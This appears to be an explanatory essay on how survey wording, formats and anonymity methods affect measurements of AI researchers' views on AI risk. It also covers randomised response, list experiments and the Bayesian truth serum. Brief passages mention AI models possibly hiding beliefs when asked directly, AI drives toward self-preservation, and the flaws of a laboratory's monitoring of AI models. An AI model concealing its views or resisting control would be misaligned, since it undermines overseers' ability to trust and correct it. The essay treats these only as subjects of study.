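Even when a survey reaches the right people, its result depends on what it asks and how respondents understand the question. For example, two surveys of people who had published papers on AI produced results that seem to conflict. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked how likely it was that future AI progress would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity, and the median answer was 5%. In 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3.4% of the answers mentioned existential risk.

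### One worry or a probability

O'Donovan and colleagues had to turn 3,718 written answers into percentages. Topic-sorting software didn't help, so one researcher sorted a tenth of the answers by hand into 65 categories. The team then revised the categories and coded every answer, giving some two or three codes, and ended up with 51 categories. In an article about the survey, the main coder acknowledged that subjective judgement had shaped the categories.

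The figure for existential risk depends on these judgements. Separate categories covered alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%). Adding these to existential risk gives 12%, more than malicious use, the largest category at 10.6%. But 12% is an upper limit, because one answer can have several codes and some of these answers were not about catastrophe. A sceptic could also merge malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use, which together account for nearly 25% of answers.

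Many of the categories describe the cause of a harm, not its size. A respondent who feared that terrorists would use AI to design a virus that kills billions of people would presumably appear under malicious use.

But regrouping can't explain most of the gap. In the 2023 survey, 58% of AI authors gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction. Grace and colleagues also showed some respondents a list of scenarios and asked how much concern each deserved, and a similar gap appears there for worries unrelated to extinction.

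| Worry | Share who thought it deserved substantial or extreme concern (Grace and colleagues) | Share who named it as their main worry (O’Donovan and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| False information | 86% | 8.8% |
| Manipulation of public opinion | 79% | 1.9% |
| Economic inequality | 71% | 3.8% |

When people can name only one worry, most of the dozens of possible worries get few mentions. The last column therefore does not show that AI researchers are indifferent to the manipulation of public opinion.

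Asking for a probability measures how likely someone thinks an event is, while an open question about worries measures what comes to mind first, which may be something the person has recently seen happen. Both results can be true of the same people. Among AI authors who thought good outcomes from advanced AI were more likely than bad ones, 48% still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes.

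O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking researchers for a probability treats them as if they had privileged knowledge of the future and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. But their own question does not record which worries respondents would rank second.

Mentioning extinction in a question may also raise the probabilities people give. Grace and colleagues asked all respondents to suppose that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. The mean for "extremely bad" was 9%, compared with 16.2% for the direct question about extinction or disempowerment, although both medians were 5%. But having to leave room for good outcomes may have lowered some of the highest answers, and some respondents may have thought disempowerment was bad but not extremely bad.

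### Percentages, odds and dates

The format of the answer can matter even more than whether the question is open or asks for a probability. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, held a tournament on threats to humanity. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. The institute also asked 912 college graduates, whose median estimates were 5% for extinction from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

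In a follow-up survey of the same sample, the institute asked respondents to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". It first showed them ten examples of probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). The median estimate was now 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI. The earlier medians were 750,000 and 600,000 times as high, respectively.

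The follow-up introduced both a new format and a list of examples, some of them extremely unlikely. To separate the two effects, one forum user suggested showing some people percentages with rare examples, such as 0.0003% for lightning, and others odds with common examples, such as 1 in 6 for rolling a five. Some respondents may also have been confused by large numbers and typed a huge X in "1 in X" to express a huge risk. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns that readers can mistake a 1 in 700 chance for a bigger risk than 1 in 500 because 700 is the larger number.

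Neither figure is a reliable measure of what the graduates believed. Many people probably think that extinction is "possible but very unlikely" and have no number in mind. On a percentage scale, 1% looks very low, but in a list that goes down to 1 in 10 million it looks high.

An employee of the institute expected the format to have less effect on experts, most of whom already had views, and on superforecasters, who are used to probabilities. This is plausible, but even a much smaller effect would matter. If asking for odds lowered the AI experts' median of 3% for extinction caused by AI by a factor of only 100, the median would be 0.03%, or about 1 in 3,300. Many safety researchers have given a percentage before and could convert it into odds. Newcomers to the field may respond more like the graduates.

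Forecasts of when something will happen also depend on the format of the question. In the 2016 round of their survey, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace and colleagues gave half of the respondents fixed years and asked how likely it was that machines would outperform people at every task by those years. They gave the other half fixed probabilities and asked for the years. The first group's answers implied a 50% chance within 34 years, and the second group's implied a 50% chance within 17. The paper calls the two formats logically equivalent but found that the choice between them affected every prediction question.

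The reason isn't clear, but the usual choice of 10, 20 and 50 years may suggest to respondents that the event is decades away. A funder who saw only one version of the question could conclude that the field expected such machines in about 2040 or in about 2057, depending on the version.

Respondents gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, and a 50% chance of being able to take over every occupation by 2116. Grace and colleagues don't know what causes this even larger gap, but the questions differed in more than the words "task" and "occupation". Before answering about all occupations, respondents had to predict when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. This may have reminded them how hard some jobs are to automate. Also, only the question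 about tasks included an instruction to assume that nothing would seriously disrupt science.

### A share of votes reported as a probability

Reporting can make a clear answer misleading. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly asks more than 300 experts for predictions about AI. In 2025 it described three scenarios for AI by the end of 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid progress, and asked "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each one as the best match for what had happened. On average, experts predicted that 23% would choose rapid progress and 28% slow progress. The institute's report presented these predicted shares as probabilities, which made it appear that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress.

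In November 2025, Yarrow Bouchard's *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* compared the flaw to misreading an election forecast. A prediction that a candidate will win 55% of the vote doesn't mean the candidate has a 55% chance of winning.

The two numbers can be far apart. Let *p* be the chance that an expert gives to rapid progress, *a* the share of panellists she expects to choose "rapid" if it happens, and *b* the share she expects to choose it if it doesn't. Her best prediction of the share is then

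*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*

In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* (2025), the pseudonymous writer titotal considers someone who puts the chance of rapid progress at 23%. If she expects 90% of the panel to say progress was rapid if it was, and 20% to say so if it wasn't, she should predict that 36% of the panel will say so. If she predicted 23% with the same expectations, that would mean she gave rapid progress only about a 4% chance. If she instead expected 70% and 5%, a prediction of 23% would mean a chance of about 28%.

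By 2 December 2025 the institute had corrected both the report and its forum announcement, which now say that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario. The statement is now accurate, but the figure is still hard to use because some respondents probably misread the question. The scenarios take up three and a half pages, with no reminder of the question at the end. One superforecaster admitted misreading it, and titotal doubts that they were the only one.

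The institute said it asked such a complicated question so that the predictions could be scored. People may still disagree in 2030 about how fast AI has progressed, but anyone will be able to count the panel's votes. The institute also said the mistake did little damage to its report, which had five main findings, each supported by several pieces of evidence. titotal accepted both points but wanted the survey to ask experts directly how likely they thought each scenario was, and to add the questions that can be scored.

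Bouchard had another objection, which the correction doesn't address. The slow scenario already included robots that could load a dishwasher and AI that could do half of all eight-hour freelance programming jobs, and respondents couldn't choose anything slower. Bouchard thought this would push their answers towards faster progress. One of the report's authors replied that "best matching" covered slower futures too, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already come true.

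### More or less of what?

The February 2026 summit survey asked leading figures in the field whether "more or less" resources should go to various risks "on the current margin". The average for misaligned AI was slightly negative (−0.14), which suggests a mild preference for cutting back, but two people with the same priorities could have given opposite answers if they disagreed about how much the risk already receives.

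Suppose the field spends $600 million a year, of which $360 million (60%) goes to work on misaligned AI. Two respondents think the right share is half, but one assumes the total will stay the same and the other assumes it will grow by 50%.

| Assumed total | Half of the total | Change from $360 million | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| $600 million | $300 million | −$60 million | Less |
| $900 million | $450 million | +$90 million | More |

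If the current share is *s*, the preferred share is *t* and the respondent expects the total to grow by a fraction *g*, the answer is "more" whenever

*t*(1 + *g*) > *s*

Growth of 50% would be modest for this field, since Manifund expected Coefficient Giving alone to more than double its spending on AI safety in 2026. If total spending doubled, anyone who wanted the problem to get more than half its current share would answer "more", even if they thought that share was far too large.

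An economist might also read "on the current margin" as referring to what the next dollar would achieve. Someone who thinks misaligned AI is by far the greatest danger could still answer "less" if they believe funders have already paid for the best projects and the next dollar would do more good elsewhere. An average of −0.14 therefore isn't evidence that leaders consider misaligned AI unimportant.

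Individual answers could give some idea of how respondents understood the question. Someone who assumes a fixed total can only give one problem more money by taking it from another. If a respondent answered "more" for several risks and never answered "less", they probably expected the total to grow or hadn't thought about the total.

### Terms that mean different things to different people

O'Donovan and colleagues found that 51% of AI researchers agreed that AGI is inevitable, but the survey didn't define AGI, and they warn that each respondent will have understood it differently. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Grace and colleagues avoided the term and asked about machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.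 An AI system that made great discoveries but couldn't repair a roof would meet Field's definition but not Grace and colleagues' description, so forecasts from the two surveys could differ by years even if all the respondents agreed about the future.

"Disempowerment" causes a similar problem. O'Donovan and colleagues used it as a code for losing agency or meaning because of automation. Grace and colleagues asked about disempowerment that was severe, permanent and comparable to extinction, but didn't say what would count. Suppose a researcher puts the chance of extinction at 2%, and the chance that people survive but permanently lose most of their economic power to machines at 30%. The researcher could answer 2% or 32%, depending on whether they consider that loss severe enough.

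"Pause" may be the least clear of these words, because it doesn't specify who would stop, what they would stop doing or for how long. A researcher might support a six-month halt by every leading company but oppose one by her own company alone. Grace and colleagues asked respondents which speed of progress would make them most optimistic, and told them to assume that any change affected all projects equally. Someone who wanted slower progress under that condition might still vote against a national law that let foreign rivals catch up. The November 2026 result that more than half of AI researchers favoured "slowing or stopping" development also combines people who want a small delay with people who want a permanent ban.

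Respondents may not know the terms a question uses. Field surveyed 111 AI experts, most of them academics and about 9% of them safety researchers, on how well they knew some basic AI safety concepts.

| Concept | Meaning | Had never heard of it or had only heard of it |
|---|---|---|
| The alignment problem | How to make AI systems reliably pursue human values and interests | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | Ways to supervise AI systems that become more capable than people | 58% |
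| Instrumental convergence | The tendency of AI systems with very different goals to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | The idea that AI should do what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed | 77% |

Field's summary wrongly states that only 21% of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence. That figure is the share who knew it well or fairly well. Some of the others knew a little about it, and some had only heard the name.

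Experts who knew AI safety concepts tended to be more worried. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that people can always turn off AI systems that behave badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. But people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject, and the safety researchers in the sample were both familiar with it and worried. Field also gave each respondent one of four short texts, three of which warned about the dangers of advanced technology. Respondents' opinions barely changed, which counts against his explanation, although a five-minute text would be unlikely to change an expert's mind.

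People can also hold a view without knowing its name. Although 63% of the experts knew little or nothing about the term "instrumental convergence", 51% agreed with a similar idea, that advanced AI would develop drives towards self-preservation and control. Asking them whether they believed in instrumental convergence would have measured their familiarity with the term as much as their opinion.

In Field's survey, 77% of the experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. Someone can consistently agree with both statements, although they sound like opposites. If the same people rated both, at least 20% must have done so. A newspaper could truthfully report either that three-quarters of experts want technical researchers to be concerned about catastrophe or that almost half think the danger is exaggerated.

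### Testing and improving questions

Survey teams can measure the effect of wording by randomly giving respondents different versions of a question, as AI Impacts has done since 2016. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of AI researchers and the public, also gave each respondent either fixed dates and asked for probabilities, or fixed probabilities and asked for dates. Comparing the answers shows how much the wording matters, but not which version comes closest to what people believe.

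The survey team must then decide what to publish. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* averages the answers from the two date formats, which is reasonable when both formats ask the same thing. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends also combining the answers about tasks and occupations, and showing the range that contains the middle half of respondents' forecasts. The range is useful, but readers also need the separate results, because a combined date somewhere between 2047 and 2116 would hide how much the answers to the two questions differed.

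There are so few safety researchers that randomising a question's wording among them can detect only large differences. A think-aloud test needs only a handful of people, who read a draft question and say everything that goes through their minds as they answer it. If 20% of respondents would misread a question, ten such interviews have an 89% chance of including at least one person who does. LEAP had to leave a question about students' use of AI out of its analysis because so many respondents had misinterpreted it, which a few interviews beforehand might have prevented.

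For very small probabilities, a survey could show respondents their answer in another format and let them change it. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* recommends using several formats when presenting risks to readers, for example by adding that 5% means five in every 100. Someone who answers 1% for extinction might reconsider after seeing "1 in 100", as might someone who answers 1 in 15 million after seeing "0.000007%".

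Surveys can replace vague questions about "more" or "less" with concrete choices. Rose Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, describes questions that ask people to divide an additional $10,000, or 100 new researchers, among several risks. Everyone then has the same amount to distribute, and giving more to one risk means giving less to another. The two respondents who disagreed about future budgets would now give the same answer. If the field spent $600 million and they had another $300 million to divide, both would give $90 million of it to misaligned AI, bringing its share of the total down to half.

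The answer still depends on the size of the sum. With only $10,000 to divide, both would give nothing to work on misaligned AI, because it would already have more than half of the money. A funder with $300 million to spend should therefore ask how people would divide $300 million.

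## Survey methods for questions people may not answer truthfully

People may answer even a clearly worded question cautiously. One forum commenter recalled feeling uneasy about entering 65% in an August 2020 survey of alignment and strategy researchers, for fear of "making myself or the community seem a bit weird".

The commenter gave their true figures anyway, so this is evidence of pressure on a survey answer but not of a false answer. Conversation seems to have affected them more. After two talks with people who they thought would dislike high estimates, they noticed that they had unintentionally given unusually low ones for how soon AI would transform society. Someone who adjusts an estimate to suit other people without noticing could do the same in a survey, and an appeal for honesty wouldn't help.

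In *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020) use "sensitivity bias" for the error that arises when people misreport or refuse to answer because a question is sensitive. They argue that it occurs only when a respondent has some person or organisation in mind, thinks this audience could work out the answer at least roughly, thinks it prefers a particular answer, and expects bad consequences for not giving that answer. They say the audience can be an employer, for example, or the respondent, if an honest answer would hurt their self-image.

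Most remedies are meant to convince respondents that nobody can work out what they answered. That would have dealt with only half of the commenter's worry, because a high published average could make the community seem weird even if nobody could trace any answer to the person who gave it.

### Why a promise of anonymity is weak

Suppose a laboratory has 40 safety researchers, and a survey asks for their employer, their seniority in four grades and their specialism from a list of five. There are 20 possible combinations of grade and specialism, with an average of two researchers in each. If the researchers were spread across the combinations at random, about one in seven would be the only person in their combination. Anyone who knew the staff could identify those researchers without seeing their names.

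Before publishing the answers to his 2021 survey, Bensinger removed names and shuffled the order, but he kept the employers that people had given and many of their comments. Only 17 people at MIRI had received the survey, so a colleague could narrow the source of any MIRI answer to at most 17 people. Respondents with high estimates of risk also tended to write more comments, which gave colleagues more writing to recognise them by. Some respondents may have left out their employer to avoid being recognised.

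Even an honest survey team can't always keep its promise of confidentiality, because a court may order it to hand over its records. Respondents also can't check what the team does with their answers, and those who doubt the promise will answer as cautiously as they would without it.

### Separating names from answers

A survey team can protect respondents partly through its procedures, instead of relying only on a promise of confidentiality. Blair and colleagues list several used in face-to-face interviews, including secret ballots, screens between the interviewer and the respondent, and recorded questions played through headphones. These add no random error to the results, so they work well when the respondent mainly fears the interviewer or bystanders. But the survey team can often reconnect names and answers later. When Alexandra Scacco asked people about taking part in riots, she linked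 answers to names only through a random code that could be matched at her home institution, which kept the link from the authorities where she was working.

Safety researchers mostly answer surveys online, so they are less likely to fear an interviewer than the organiser, a funder, an employer or a colleague who downloads the data. An outside host, such as a university with no stake in the field, can collect the answers and give the organiser only totals. Respondents still have to trust the host, whose server may record the time and internet address of each reply.

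One-time codes reduce how much respondents have to trust the people running a survey. The organiser gives each invited person a random code that the host will accept once, which keeps outsiders from answering and stops anyone from answering twice. If the organiser records who received which code and the host records which answers came with it, the two can identify everyone by combining their records. Having people at a conference draw sealed codes from a box prevents this. A cryptographic technique called a blind signature prevents it online. The organiser approves a code without seeing it, and the host can later check that the code is valid without learning whose it is.

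Tokens also have drawbacks. An organiser who can't tell who has replied can't send reminders only to people who haven't, or check how nonrespondents differ from respondents, as AI Impacts did. Tokens sent to work addresses pass through the employer's mail system, which was a problem for the proposed conditional pledge too.

Published results can still identify people. A common safeguard is to publish results only for groups above a minimum size, such as ten respondents. This would rule out separate results for most technical safety organisations, which are too small. Even with this safeguard, readers can sometimes work out one person's answer by subtracting one result from another. Suppose a report says that 8 of a laboratory's 12 respondents favour a pause, and another table says that 7 of the 11 who are not managers do. Both groups are larger than ten, but readers can infer that the only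 manager who responded favours a pause.

A minimum group size doesn't protect respondents when everyone in the group gives the same answer. If all ten respondents from a laboratory say that its safety plan will fail, their employer knows what each of them said. Preventing this requires hiding what each person's answer means, as well as their name.

### Randomised response

Warner, in *Randomized Response* (1965), proposed doing this with a spinner. For a survey of safety researchers, the procedure could work as follows.

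1. The survey team writes a sensitive statement and its opposite, such as "My employer's safety plan will probably fail" and "My employer's safety plan will probably not fail".
2. The respondent spins the spinner where nobody else can see it. It points to the sensitive statement with a known probability *p*, and otherwise to the opposite.
3. She says whether the statement it points to is true for her, but never reveals which statement it was.

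Someone who answers "yes" therefore may or may not expect the plan to fail. Utrecht University's *Randomized Response* describes a version that uses dice, playing cards or coins instead of the spinner.

Although single answers are ambiguous, the total is informative because the team knows *p*. If π is the true share of people who agree with the sensitive statement, the expected share of yes answers is

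λ = *p*π + (1 − *p*)(1 − π)

Solving for π gives the estimator

estimate of π = (λ + *p* − 1) / (2*p* − 1)

Suppose 60 researchers answer, *p* is 0.75, and 18 of them (30%) think the plan will fail. On average, 13.5 of those 18 will say yes, and so will 10.5 of the other 42. That makes 24 yes answers, or 40%. The estimate is (0.40 + 0.75 − 1) / 0.5 = 0.30, which matches the true share.

In practice the spinner will rarely produce exactly 24. With 28 yes answers the estimate would be 43%, and with fewer than 15 it would be negative. The variance of the estimate for *n* respondents is

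π(1 − π)/*n* + *p*(1 − *p*)/(*n*(2*p* − 1)²)

where π(1 − π)/*n* is the ordinary error from sampling and the rest comes from the spinner. For these 60 researchers, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) rises from about 6 points with a direct question to about 13 with the spinner. The survey team would need about 274 respondents to get back to 6.

The noise from the spinner remains even if everyone in the group answers. If the 60 researchers are a laboratory's entire safety staff, a direct question has no sampling error, but randomised response still has a standard error of about 11 points. If all 1,100 people in the field answered, the standard error would be 2.6 points. A team running a national poll can make up for the noise by interviewing more people, but in a small field the number of researchers limits how far a team can do this.

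A value of *p* closer to one half protects respondents better but makes the estimate noisier. At exactly one half, the answers contain no information.

| Probability *p* of the sensitive statement | Chance that someone who says yes agrees with it | Standard error with 60 respondents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (a direct question) | 100% | 6 points |
| 0.9 | 79% | 8 points |
| 0.75 | 56% | 13 points |
| 0.6 | 39% | 32 points |

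The table assumes that 30% of researchers actually expect the plan to fail. At *p* = 0.75, an employer who saw a researcher's "yes" would raise the estimated chance that she expects this from 30% to 56%. She could truthfully say that the spinner might explain her answer, but she might not want to rely on that when she is being considered for promotion.

Respondents must also follow the instructions, and Warner left it to experiments to find out whether they would. The formula magnifies the error from people who don't follow them, just as it magnifies random error. If a tenth of the 60 researchers said no whatever the spinner showed, because "yes" sounds disloyal, the share of yes answers would drop from 40% to 36% and the estimate from 30% to 22%.

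DRZE's *Randomized response* describes a simpler design that needs no spinner. In a survey about doping, people whose mothers were born between January and April had to say yes regardless, while the others answered truthfully. The researchers didn't know the mothers' birthdays, but they knew how common births in those months were. If a third of the mothers were born in those months, this design protects someone who says yes exactly as well as Warner's does at *p* = 0.75, with a standard error of 10 points instead of 13.

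Anyone who says "no" in the doping survey reveals their true answer. That does no harm if only "yes" is embarrassing. But safety researchers can face pressure in both directions, and someone who thinks the danger is small may find "no" harder to say than "yes" among alarmed colleagues. Warner's design protects them too, because neither response reveals a person's true answer.

Both designs estimate a share of people, not an average probability. Warner suggested splitting a quantity such as income into five classes and asking a separate randomised question about each, which would also work for estimates of extinction risk. But each extra question would reveal a little more about the respondent, and the estimate for each class would have its own noise.

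### List experiments

A list experiment hides a sensitive answer inside a count. The survey team randomly divides respondents into two groups and asks one of them how many of these statements are true:

- I have changed employer in the past three years.
- I supervise at least two other researchers.
- I have published a paper this year.
- I studied physics.

One group of respondents gets a list of statements, and the other group gets the same list plus "I think my employer's safety plan will probably fail". Respondents report only how many of the statements are true, not which ones. If the first group averages 1.7 and the second 2.0, about 30% of respondents agree with the added statement. Frye and colleagues used this method to estimate Vladimir Putin's support in Russia.

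Blair and colleagues illustrate the list experiment with a survey of 1,927 Kenyans about the 2007 election. One group saw a list of four items, such as having met a politician personally, and reported that an average of 1.73 applied to them. Adding an item about voting for a party or politician because of a gift of money raised the average to 1.96, which implies that money had influenced about 23% of voters, clearly more than the share who admitted it when asked directly. For another group, the added item was about merely receiving money, and the implied share was about 20%, close to the share who said so when asked directly.

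The estimated share of people influenced by payments is higher than the estimated share who received them. That would be odd if true, but each estimate has a standard error of about five points, so chance alone could explain the difference.

List experiments are noisy because only half the respondents see the sensitive statement, and answers to the other statements add variation. Blair and colleagues calculate that under typical conditions a list experiment has about 14 times the variance of a direct question, so a team would need 28,000 respondents to match the precision of 2,000 direct answers. The next table applies their formula, with their typical values for the other statements, to a case where the sensitive statement is true of 30% of respondents.

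| Method | Standard error with 60 respondents | Standard error if all 1,100 people in the field answer |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 6 points | None |
| Randomised response, *p* = 0.75 | 13 points | 2.6 points |
| List experiment | 24 points | 5.5 points |

Better designs can make list experiments more precise. A double list experiment halves the variance by showing everyone two different lists, one of which includes the sensitive statement. With 60 respondents, the standard error would still be about 17 percentage points. Teams can also choose innocuous statements that are rarely true of the same person, so that most people's counts are similar. This also protects respondents, because fewer of them will have to reveal their view by reporting that all five statements are true.

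### How large the bias usually is

Randomised response and list experiments can reduce the bias that arises if people answer direct questions untruthfully, but they always make the estimates less precise. Whether they are worth using depends on how much people distort their direct answers.

Blair and colleagues tried to collect every list experiment conducted up to the end of 2017, published or not. They found 487 and compared the results with those of direct questions in the 264 where researchers had expected people to overstate or understate something. The difference was typically below 10 percentage points. It averaged about 12 points in the 68 where researchers expected overstatement and, according to a later list of corrections, *Errata*, 3.5 points in the 196 where they expected understatement.

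How much people misreported depended heavily on the subject. They overstated their support for authoritarian regimes by about 14 points and understated vote buying by about 8. Blair and colleagues were surprised to find almost no bias in answers about prejudice based on race, religion and sexual orientation, where many researchers had expected people to hide their views. They warn that list experiments are noisy, so in most cases they could rule out average biases of 10 or 15 points but not smaller ones. They also could not check either method against the truth, because nobody knows it for most of these subjects.

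None of these results comes from safety researchers, but they suggest which questions are most likely to produce false answers. Bias was largest when people feared an audience that could punish them. An AI company can dismiss its staff, though not imprison them, so questions about an employer's safety plan or executives seem more likely to produce false answers than questions about when AGI will arrive. A researcher who gives an unpopular date for AGI risks some embarrassment, but the studies of prejudice suggest that embarrassment distorts anonymous answers less than many people assume.

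According to *Errata*, a list experiment with 1,000 respondents is likely to come closer to the truth than a direct question only if the direct question is off by more than 5.6 points. With 2,000 respondents, the threshold is 3.9 points. By the same reasoning, the threshold for a laboratory sample of 60 is about 23 points, or about 11 for randomised response with *p* = 0.75. Few of the biases in the review were that large. Blair and colleagues judge that 98 of the 264 list experiments were so small that asking directly would probably have given a better answer.

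Proving that a bias exists is even harder. With 1,000 respondents, comparing answers to a direct question with the results of a list experiment can reliably detect a bias only if it exceeds 16 percentage points. Even if nearly every safety researcher took part and the two results agreed, enough of them could still be hiding their views to matter to a funder.

The direct question and the list experiment could also agree because opposite pressures cancel out. Suppose 40% of a group privately favour a pause, a tenth of the group hide that they favour one, and another tenth falsely say they do. Both the direct question and a perfect list experiment would give 40%, although a fifth of the direct answers would be false. Blair and colleagues note that nearly all the studies they reviewed assumed that all misreporting went in the same direction. Comparing laboratory employees with staff at nonprofits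 might separate the two pressures, but a list experiment with 2,000 people can reliably detect only differences between groups of more than 20 percentage points.

In a field this small, asking directly with good technical anonymity is probably better for most questions. An indirect method makes more sense when an answer could lead to someone losing their job, especially if the survey covers most of the field. Blair and colleagues point out that protecting respondents may be reason enough to accept the loss of precision. Leaked direct answers could end careers even if everyone had answered honestly.

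### Rewarding honest answers

Dražen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, takes a different approach. It pays people for honest answers to questions whose correct answers nobody can check. Each respondent gives an answer and predicts what share of respondents will give each possible answer. The score for an answer is

ln(actual share who gave it / average predicted share)

where the average is a geometric mean. An answer that is more common than people predicted therefore earns a positive score, and one that is less common earns a negative score. Respondents also earn points for accurate predictions.

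Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, used the same idea to find correct answers. They asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most wrongly said yes and expected nearly everyone to agree with them. The minority who correctly said no also expected most people to say yes. As a result, "no" got more votes than people had predicted. The "surprisingly popular" rule selects the answer that gets more votes than predicted, even if most people reject it.

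To illustrate both ideas, suppose a laboratory's staff are asked whether its monitoring of AI models works. If it does, 90% will think so. If it doesn't, 60% will still think it does, because only some have run into the flaws. Everyone knows these rates and considers the two possibilities equally likely before taking their own experience into account.

| The researcher's own view | Chance she gives to flawed monitoring | Share she predicts will say it works | Her expected score for saying "it works" | Her expected score for saying "it doesn't" |
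|---|---|---|---|---|
| It works | 40% | 78% | +0.02 | −0.33 |
| It doesn't | 80% | 66% | −0.12 | +0.17 |

In both rows, the honest answer has the higher expected score. A researcher's own view is evidence about what her colleagues have seen, so people who hold a view expect it to be more common than other people do. Someone who doubts the monitoring predicts that 34% of the staff share her doubts, while someone who trusts it predicts 22%. The doubter therefore expects her answer to be more common than the average prediction.

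If the monitoring is flawed, 60% of the staff will say it works, but on average they will predict that about 73% will say so. "It doesn't" is then the surprisingly popular answer, with 40% choosing it against a predicted 27%, and it is correct. If the monitoring is sound, 90% will say it works and the average prediction will be about 77%, so the surprisingly popular answer is "it works". A majority vote would give "it works" in both cases.

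Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 questions about US state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. The improvement was 48% for state capitals but only 14% for general knowledge, where people often predicted that others' answers would be split almost evenly. According to MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences, the economist Aurelien Baillon similarly cautions that if respondents have no idea what others think and guess 50% each time, the surprisingly popular answer is the same as the majority's.

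All these test questions had known answers. The rule can also be applied to questions nobody can settle, such as whether a pause would make AI safer, but there is no way to check how often it is right about them. Prelec and colleagues also stress that the rule can only identify the answer best supported by respondents' evidence, which may be incomplete or misleading.

The theory assumes that there are many respondents, that they start from the same background beliefs and reason correctly from them, and that each respondent's peers are answering honestly. All of these assumptions are harder to meet in a small, close-knit field.

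The number of respondents matters because the score compares an answer's actual share with its predicted share. Suppose everyone predicts that 1% will choose an eccentric answer, and only one person does. With 1,000 respondents, the answer's actual share would be 0.1%, and that person would score −2.3. With ten respondents, its share would be 10%, and the same person would score +2.3, far more than any honest answer in the example earns. Later researchers designed a version for yes-or-no questions that works with as few as three people, but it depends heavily on the assumption that respondents share background beliefs.

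Safety researchers may not have such shared beliefs. In Bensinger's survey, respondents from MIRI and from OpenAI gave average risk estimates almost 60 points apart, so the two groups probably wouldn't draw the same conclusions about colleagues from the same experience. The serum can also fail if researchers know each other's views too well, because a researcher who has heard her colleagues' opinions doesn't need to infer them from her own. If everyone knew exactly how the group was divided, each answer's share would equal its predicted share, every answer would score zero, and a lie would score as well as an honest answer.

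Respondents who know each other can also coordinate their answers. Suppose 40% of 60 respondents favour a pause and the average prediction is 45%, so a pause is less popular than expected. If eight supporters lower their predictions from 45% to zero, the average falls to 39%, and a pause becomes the surprisingly popular answer. Prelec and colleagues recognise that this kind of manipulation is likely on controversial topics, and suggest using the truth serum's payments to discourage it. But a small payment may not deter someone who hopes to influence a government's AI policy.

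Payments can't replace anonymity, because a $20 bonus won't persuade anyone to risk a job at an AI company. Paying people according to their answers also requires some link between answers and respondents, which technical anonymity tries to remove.

*Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* describes AE Studio's 2024 survey, which provides rough data for trying the surprisingly popular rule. Most respondents did not expect AGI within five years but thought their community did, so the rule would favour a later date.

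That would be a weak reason to expect AGI later. In the Philadelphia example, people mispredict because a minority knows something that the majority doesn't. Alignment researchers may have mispredicted because colleagues who expect AGI soon write about it more. In that case, the surprisingly popular answer only shows which side wrote less. The respondents also didn't predict percentages, so nobody can apply the rule exactly.

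No published survey of safety researchers appears to have used randomised response, a list experiment or the Bayesian truth serum. The closest thing to an exception is *Hidden Topics* (Chupilkin, 2026), which used a list experiment to look for beliefs that AI models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI might hide when asked directly.

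## Combining methods to measure agreement and dissent in a small field

A funder who sees only the average of researchers' answers learns little from it, even if every answer is honest. Suppose the researchers in three fields, with 100 in each, rate the statement "AI development should slow down" from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree).

| Field | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | Average | Standard deviation | Chance that two random members take opposite sides |
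|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly undecided | 0 | 20 | 60 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 8% |
| Evenly spread | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 1.4 | 32% |
| Two camps | 45 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 45 | 0 | 1.9 | 51% |

The average is zero in all three fields. A grant for work on a slowdown would bother few people in the first field, but in the third, half would think it essential and half would think it harmful.

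The standard deviation, which measures how far answers typically lie from the average, distinguishes these three fields, but it doesn't always show when a field is split into camps. If 25 researchers answered −2, 50 answered 0 and 25 answered +2, the standard deviation would be 1.4, the same as in the evenly spread field. The simplest solution is to publish how many people gave each answer.

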